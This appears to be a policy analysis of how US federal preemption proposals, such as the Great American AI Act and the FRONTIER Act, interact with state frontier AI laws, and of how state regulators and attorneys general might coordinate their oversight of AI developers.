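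The White House opposed Utah's HB 286 and so stopped a Republican-led state from adopting much the same rules as three Democratic-led ones. The bill would have made state laws more alike. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes pressure on Republican allies, in Utah and Florida, as one of the administration's three main tactics, alongside the executive order and attempts at preemption.

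Other states went ahead. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of Illinois's frontier AI bill, dismissed Trump's threat and told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent". Republican legislators also introduced AI bills in 2026, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum.

Threats seem to work best on legislators who belong to the president's party and need its goodwill. If so, threats may widen the differences between states, because Republican-led states hold back while Democratic-led ones keep passing AI laws. Threats also do little for a frontier developer, which must follow the laws of New York and Illinois whatever Utah decides.

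### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, to collect comments before introducing a bill. The draft was the first bipartisan attempt to combine preemption of state AI laws with federal duties for developers.

Section 121 would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. A document from Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another California law, AB 1008, among the laws that would be overridden, according to Roll Call reporting cited in Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great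 American AI Act* (2026).

Readers of the draft disagreed about whether it would override the states' frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not override Illinois's new law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could preempt all three states' frontier laws. The law firm's reading seems more likely, because if a duty to describe training data regulates development, then a duty to explain how a company assesses a model's dangers before release probably does too.

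In return, large frontier developers would have to write and follow plans for dealing with risks before they released new models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would make the center permanent and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The largest developers would face federal audits.

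Obernolte said the country needed a clear federal framework that promotes innovation and protects people from emerging risks (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Supporters also want to spare developers from following many laws at once. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which opposes the draft, accepted a year earlier that preemption would in principle help make rules consistent and simplify compliance.

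Roll Call (2026) reported that the group's president, Brad Carson, called the draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum. He argued that states had been the backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". A company could argue, for instance, that a state rule on chatbots regulates development because obeying it means retraining the model.

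This is a serious weakness of the draft, because many laws fall on both sides of its boundary. Texas forbids both creating and using AI with certain harmful intentions, so the draft might freeze half of the Texas statute. The three-year limit adds further uncertainty. If Congress had not agreed on a successor by then, the state laws could return, and developers would have to rebuild the compliance programmes they had closed.

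### A narrower bill in July

Obernolte and Trahan answered some of these objections in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced in late July. It turns one part of the June draft into a bill. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, but only on transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

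A state might argue that the word "new" protects laws already in force. The summary suggests otherwise, but a court would start from the text of the bill.

The two proposals would probably affect the main state laws as follows:

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Probably frozen for three years | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports |
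| California's training data law | Frozen | Probably stays |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Employers' duties stay; duties on developers uncertain | Stays |
| Texas's general AI statute | Limits on creating AI may be frozen | Stays |
| Companion chatbot laws | Mostly stay | Stay |

The July bill would leave in place generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules on their own purchases and use of AI. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three subjects on which the bill would override state law, so that part of California's law might also remain in force.

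Most of the federal duties would be stricter than the state duties they displaced. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements and pay for a yearly audit. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company followed the rules.

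The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. None of the three state laws gives officials this power.

The bill would also change which companies are covered. The states' heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, while the bill would count a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in such spending would be subject to the federal duties but not the states' heaviest ones. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in spending would be subject only to the states' duties.

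### What would be left for state attorneys general?

States would lose the power to make these rules but could help enforce them. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations. The verification part of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives federal cases priority over state ones. A state could not sue a developer while the US attorney general had a case open over the same violation. If the state had sued first, a federal case would put the state's case on hold. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

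This avoids duplicate lawsuits and gives developers one set of results. But a federal government friendly to a developer might take over a state's strong case and settle it cheaply.

The bill would also displace some state liability law. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the licensed organisation that had assessed it only in federal court, and only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. They would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The immunity may persuade more firms to offer assessments, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

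### A minimum, a maximum or a ban

Congress can set a minimum standard (a floor), which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a maximum (a ceiling), which requires nothing of lenient states. A single federal standard is both a floor and a ceiling. Congress can also ban state laws without putting a federal rule in their place, as the House tried to do in 2025.

Suppose Illinois requires an audit every year, California requires none, and Congress chooses two years as its standard:

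| Federal law | Audits in Illinois | Audits in California | Do the differences end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Every year | Every two years | No |
| Maximum | Every two years | None | No |
| Single standard | Every two years | Every two years | Yes |
| Ban without a federal rule | None | None | Yes, because nobody has to audit |

Only a single federal standard would give companies the same duties everywhere while keeping protections in place. A federal ban on state AI laws would also end the differences between states, but only on the subjects it covers, and it would do so by removing the rules. Even a single standard can be applied differently from state to state if fifty attorneys general enforce it.

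The July bill sets close to a single standard for catastrophic risk. In a new summary on 19 November, Trahan asked instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force. That would answer Carson's objection but give developers much less uniformity. A frontier developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law, and since one audit can serve the whole country, Illinois would in effect set the national audit schedule.

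Under a federal floor, someone also has to decide which law is more protective. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York's 72 hours would clearly be stricter. The comparison is harder if a state requires faster reports but covers fewer kinds of incident. Courts would probably have to settle such cases one at a time, unless Congress gave an agency the job.

### Congress after the midterms

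The Senate worked on its own version in the autumn. Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published the text by mid-September.

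By the end of that month the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Meanwhile, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

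Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the result could bring a federal standard. A ban on state AI laws that imposes no federal duties now has very little chance, since Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote. But a federal minimum standard that let California go further would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate first.

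Each side therefore needs something from the other. In June the White House was already offering a trade in which Congress would preempt state AI laws and pass federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Such a package could still leave many state laws in force. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft promised a single federal rulebook, but its savings clause might have preserved many state laws on bias audits and transparency, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

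H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws take effect on 1 January.

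## How could state AI regulators coordinate?

From January 2027, officials in California, New York and Illinois will all receive safety reports from the same few frontier developers, and no joint body can settle disagreements among those officials. Legislators, attorneys general and privacy regulators from many states already cooperate on AI. They have influenced at least one bill and run several joint investigations, but their AI groups have little staff or money of their own.

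### Legislators' groups

The largest group, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, grew from just over 60 lawmakers to more than 200 by October 2024, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Connecticut's James Maroney chaired its bipartisan steering committee. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that organised the meetings, listed Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas among the other members.

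The group had no power over its members. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, the members said they planned to release draft bills by January 2025, but that a draft by some of them would not imply endorsement by the rest. Two members, Rodriguez and Capriglione, sponsored very different laws. Rodriguez's 2024 Colorado law required companies to take care to avoid discrimination, while Capriglione's Texas law, which he wrote with help from a conservative think tank, forbids only AI developed or deployed with harmful intent.

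Because the group depended on an outside host, it was easy to disrupt. Critics of state AI laws accused its host, the Future of Privacy Forum, of promoting those laws. The host, which gets over 90% of its funding from the private sector, replied that it had been a neutral facilitator, but withdrew in February 2025 to protect its non-partisan reputation. The effort then lost some momentum, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, which appeared on the website of one of those critics. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported that members were still planning meetings that July. In September, Princeton University opened a separate forum where legislators could learn about AI policy from a neutral host rather than from lobbyists and advocacy groups (Kshirsagar,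 *The State AI Policy Forum*, 2025).

A much smaller group had a clearer effect on a law. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, started a private group chat in 2025 for legislators working on frontier AI. By March 2026 it had nine members from seven states, all Democrats, who shared bill language and compared what lobbyists had told them, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Bores said he and his co-sponsor had dropped a weakened section on third-party audits, partly because other members feared later audit laws would require no more than it did. Illinois, which also has a member in the chat, passed an audit requirement in July.

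This is Bores's own account, and New York's governor was pressing for California's text, which had no audit requirement either. But if his account is right, the legislators gave up a weak rule in one state to protect the chance of a stronger one elsewhere, which they would not have done if they were only copying each other's bills.

### Attorneys general

In November 2025, attorneys general Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, launched a joint AI Task Force. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) lists OpenAI and Microsoft as partners, along with the Attorney General Alliance, a non-profit forum that helps run the task force. According to Duffy's *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers*, the task force aims to develop voluntary "basic safeguards" for developers.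 It does not seem to have published any yet.

The attorneys general have done more through temporary coalitions. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about children's safety, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). Another coalition asked thirteen companies to commit to safety tests and recall procedures by 16 January 2026. Four states led that coalition, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General invited the companies to arrange meetings with only two of them, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. These states acted as informal lead authorities, although every other attorney general could still act alone.

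OpenAI's experience shows how loose this cooperation is. By June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general was investigating the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* identifies New York and California as the leaders. In August, Iowa and 14 other states opened a separate inquiry into a cybersecurity incident. On 14 October, Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults.

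Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* reports that the eight states coordinated their suits but filed them separately so that local juries could hear them. The states want fines, deletion of data and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts certain safeguards. If an Iowa court grants such an order and another state's court refuses, OpenAI cannot halt testing for Iowa alone. Statutes that don't mention AI could therefore fragment AI policy more than the frontier laws do.

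Party also divides the coalitions. All 15 attorneys general in the Iowa-led inquiry are Republicans, as are seven of the eight who sued OpenAI. OpenAI had joined the bipartisan task force eleven months before the suits. It said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Joint enforcement against social media led to an $18 billion settlement with Meta in August 2026, in which the company also agreed to stronger protection for children on Facebook and Instagram. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, counted 52 attorneys general in the deal.

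The closest AI case, involving Character.AI, is still open. Several states investigated the company, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after a lawsuit over a child's suicide. When the company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general asked that any sale protect users' private conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had already restricted minors' access to some features, but a buyer could lift those restrictions.

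### Privacy regulators and uniform laws

The Consortium of Privacy Regulators began in April 2025 with eight members and had twelve by August 2026: California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of eleven states. Members share expertise, meet regularly and coordinate investigations under a cooperation agreement. According to CalPrivacy's *State Collaboration Continues Growing as Vermont Joins Consortium of Privacy Regulators* (2026), they can do this because state privacy laws are similar. Most give people the same basic rights to delete their data or stop its sale.

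The Consortium has had little visible effect on AI. In June 2025, California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, and attorneys general from at least six states asked the Senate to drop the moratorium on state AI laws, the law firm Orrick (2025) reported. CalPrivacy's list of its recent cases includes none that it brought with another state. New York and Illinois, two of the three states with frontier laws, do not belong to the Consortium.

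The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the uniform securities acts, would be the obvious author of a model AI law. Its members are more than 300 lawyers, judges and law professors appointed by the states. A committee of commissioners first studies whether a subject needs a uniform law. If it does, a drafting committee works on the text for at least two years, and at least 20 states must vote for it at the annual meeting. Each state legislature then decides whether to enact it.

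The Uniform Law Commission has so far not taken up the regulation of AI companies. Since September 2023 it has been studying a law on how state governments use AI themselves, covering purchasing, audits and appeals, according to CDIA, a trade association of consumer data companies. The commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists new projects on forged property deeds and on who keeps the pets after a divorce, but none on AI. The four acts it approved in July 2026, described in Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*, do not deal with AI either.

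### What is missing

| Body | Permanent staff | Own income | Shared data | Common standards | Penalty for leaving | Way to settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators' working group | None known since its host left | None known | Advice and draft bills | Drafts that bind nobody | None | None |
| Attorneys general's AI Task Force | Help from a non-profit | None known | None announced | Voluntary safeguards, planned | None | None |
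| Consortium of Privacy Regulators | None known | None known | Expertise and help with cases | Only the overlap between state laws | None known | None known |
| Uniform Law Commission | Yes | Mainly from states | Not its task | Uniform acts, but none on AI companies | None | Votes on texts, not on cases |
| DSK | None | None | No common database of decisions | Joint guidance | None | Votes, but members can opt out |
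| NAIC | 576 budgeted posts | $175.2 million budgeted for 2026 | Central database of insurers' accounts | Model laws and accreditation standards | Loss of accreditation for dropping the standards | Votes on standards; states decide their own cases |
| NASAA | Yes | Yes | Electronic filing and licensing systems | Model rules and joint reviews | None | Lead examiners in joint reviews, but no binding vote |

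The AI groups look more like Germany's conference of data protection authorities (DSK) than the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). But their job is harder than the DSK's, because state AI laws differ while the DSK's members mostly apply the same law. Even the NAIC cannot force a state to accept another state's decision. Its advantage is that its members can see the same data, use the same analysts and lose something if they drop the common standards.

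The offices that will receive frontier developers' reports also have no joint body, and none belongs to the privacy Consortium. New York's law offers a starting point. The state's office may share incident reports with other government bodies at its discretion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office will be cautious about sharing them unless the recipient can keep them confidential.

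### One safety report, two answers

Suppose a California-based developer writes a single safety report for all states. The report contains its safety framework and its assessment of a new model, including two pages on how the developer prevents the model from helping with cyberattacks. California accepts the report, but New York finds it inadequate because New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California's only requires them to describe their approach.

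At present each state decides for itself. New York's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, and a court would decide whether two pages were enough, quite possibly after more than a year. California's approval would be no defence. The state laws provide for accepting an equivalent federal standard, but not another state's decision. Illinois officials must list the federal rules that qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

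The developer would probably avoid the lawsuit by adding a few pages and publishing the longer report everywhere, since a separate, shorter version for California would save it nothing. The stricter state's rules therefore tend to prevail, and a lenient state cannot shield the company. Crowell & Moring mention a voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws, which suggests that the industry already thinks this way.

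Legislators and campaigners have written model AI laws, and members of Congress have drafted federal standards. But no one seems to have published a detailed plan for accrediting state AI offices, appointing a lead state or creating an AI compact, so those ideas have to be borrowed from other fields.

### A model law with accreditation

States could enact the same AI law, and a body of their peers could accredit each state's AI office if it had the staff and procedures to apply that law. They would not need permission from Congress. The legislators' working group favoured model bills, though not accreditation. ALEC, an association of mostly conservative legislators and companies, already has a rival text, the *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would create an AI office whose first task is to identify regulatory barriers to AI. States could therefore end up choosing between model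 laws with opposite aims.

A common text would remove the difference in wording that caused the dispute over the developer's report. New York could still think two pages were too few. It would decide for itself, no faster than now, and California could not shield the company from that decision. The accreditors would check whether California had competent staff and sound procedures, but would not overrule its decision on one report. If they copied the NAIC's timetable, their next full review could be almost five years away.

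The design's main weakness is that most states would lose nothing by failing the review. Accreditation works in insurance because a state that loses it exposes its home insurers to repeated examinations by other states. Iowa, for example, has many insurers to protect but no leading AI developer. California does have leading developers, but only two other states currently have frontier AI laws that would let them question a developer's report.

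### A lead state with mutual recognition

Under this design, one state would review the report and the others would accept the result. Each legislature would have to change its law. The simplest way would be to extend the clause on equivalent federal standards to cover other states' decisions. The closest published proposals are the German authorities' "one for all" principle and Mark Uyeda's suggestion that a company register its securities offering in only one state.

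If the lead state is where the developer is headquartered, California decides, perhaps within weeks, and New York must accept the two pages. This is the fastest of the four designs and the only one in which a single lenient state can always shield the company. It would also bring back the race to the bottom that frontier laws now largely avoid, because a developer could move its headquarters to change which state judged its safety report for the whole country.

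States could agree that the state where a company has the most users takes the lead in regulating it, since users do not move when the company does. But that state would usually be California, which would then in effect make the decisions for the whole country.

States could also let each other object to a lead state's draft decision, as data protection authorities can in the EU. Authorities there have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects the objection, the European Data Protection Board normally has one month to decide. It can extend that by another month, and then by two more weeks if it cannot reach a two-thirds majority. On that timetable, New York would have an answer between two and three and a half months after California circulated its draft. A lenient state could then shield the company only if enough other states agreed with it. But the states would first have to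 create a board, and a voluntary board's decisions would not bind New York, just as the DSK's votes do not bind Bavaria.

### An interstate compact

States could create such a board by law through a compact, as they did for life insurance products. Each state would enact the same contract, and a joint commission would decide whether a report met the common standard.

The Constitution forbids states to enter "any Agreement or Compact" with one another without the consent of Congress. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), however, the Supreme Court has required consent only for agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government's. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it let states run a joint tax commission without consent. The members could leave at any time and reject the commission's rules, and the commission gave them no powers that they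 lacked individually.

An AI commission that only advised its members would easily pass this test. One that could overrule New York would be harder to defend, because New York could not reject the decision without leaving the compact. Such a commission would be more likely to fail the test if it controlled models that the federal government also regulated or used for national security.

A second reason to ask for Congress's consent is that it could let a compact's standards override conflicting state statutes. The life insurance compact operates without consent. Its standard let insurers refuse to pay if a customer died by suicide within two years of buying a policy, while Colorado's statute allowed only one year. In *Amica Life v. Wertz* (2020), Colorado's Supreme Court held that the legislature could not empower the commission to override a state statute, at least without Congress's approval.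 A developer that relied on an AI commission's approval could face the same problem in New York, whose statute includes the words "in detail". If Congress consents to a compact on a subject within its own powers, the compact has the force of federal law and would override that statute.

If California, New York and Illinois were the only members and had one vote each, Illinois would settle the dispute. The commission could decide in weeks if the compact set a deadline. It would take two lenient states to shield the company. As more states joined, New York's single vote would count for less, even though it has many more users than most other states. The strictest large states might therefore stay out, as California and Florida did with life insurance. They have little reason to join while their own laws already prevail in practice. Congress could also refuse consent or attach conditions to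 it.

### Federal standards with a role for states

Congress could set the standard itself and let states help enforce it. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not order state officials to enforce federal law, but it can invite them to. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act takes this approach. CSIS sees the modest state laws, which largely mirror what developers already do, as a possible blueprint for a federal framework that would replace them.

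In this design, a federal court would decide whether the two pages met the federal minimum, probably after a year or more. California's opinion would not matter, so a lenient state could not shield the company. But under the bill, New York's attorney general would have to wait if the federal government brought its own case over the same violation. The most serious objection is that states would give up their own rules for a standard whose enforcement could change with each president. A federal minimum like the one Trahan now wants would partly answer this objection, because New York could still demand more detail under its own law.

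Congress could instead require states to accept one another's reports by a deadline, such as 2029, or lose their reporting laws. It set a similar deadline for insurance agents' licences in 1999. The effect would depend on how Congress measured compliance. If it required a majority of the 56 states and territories to comply, as it did in 1999, 26 jurisdictions would have to join the three that already have frontier laws. If it tested each state separately, New York would have to accept California's decision or lose its own law. The deadline would then help a lenient state shield a company from stricter states, unless Congress also set a minimum standard for the lead state's review.

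### Where AI differs from insurance and data protection

The NAIC serves thousands of insurers, while the frontier laws' main duties fall on a few developers. If five developers each published four reports a year, three states that each read every report would read 60 copies in total, while one joint office could read 20. That saving could justify a handful of shared analysts, but not an organisation with hundreds of staff. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of supervision, and states could fund a small joint office the same way. But if five developers paid equal shares and one left the market, each of the others would pay 25% more and would have a strong reason to press for a smaller budget.

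A joint office would be useful mainly because technical staff are scarce. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told Axios that often only one or two people in a legislature try to lead on AI. Regulators have a similar problem when they need to judge whether a developer's tests were any good. Analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners grade insurers' securities on behalf of every state. Shared AI analysts could likewise assess a developer's tests, and each state would still decide how to respond.

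AI also changes faster than states can formally coordinate. If the Uniform Law Commission began drafting in February 2027, it could not approve a text before July 2029, and legislatures would act later still. New York adopted most of California's text within six months of its enactment, a speed that IAPP's *The new frontier* calls remarkable, and Illinois followed about three months later. Copying has so far worked much better than drafting by committee, but every copy contains the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which three legislatures may have to update separately. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that New York's office can add reporting duties by itself. If only New York does so, the states' requirements will diverge again.

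States do not license AI developers the way they license insurers. Large developers will need a current disclosure statement to operate in New York or Illinois, but it covers names, owners and contacts, not the safety of their models. State officials also do not examine developers regularly, so a lead state would have no examination report for others to rely on. The closest equivalent is the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028. Other states could agree to accept these audits, though the audits will not cover whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

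The enforcers also differ, because voters in 43 states elect their attorney general, while most insurance commissioners are appointed. An attorney general who wins a case against a well-known AI company at home can tell voters about it, but gets little credit for accepting another state's decision. The suits against OpenAI fit this pattern, since eight offices with much the same evidence chose eight courts. Elections can also undo an agreement, because a new attorney general may not want to follow a lead state run by the other party. Attorneys general can still cooperate, as the Meta settlement shows, but these pressures make joint cases against one company easier to sustain than a permanent promise to defer to another state.
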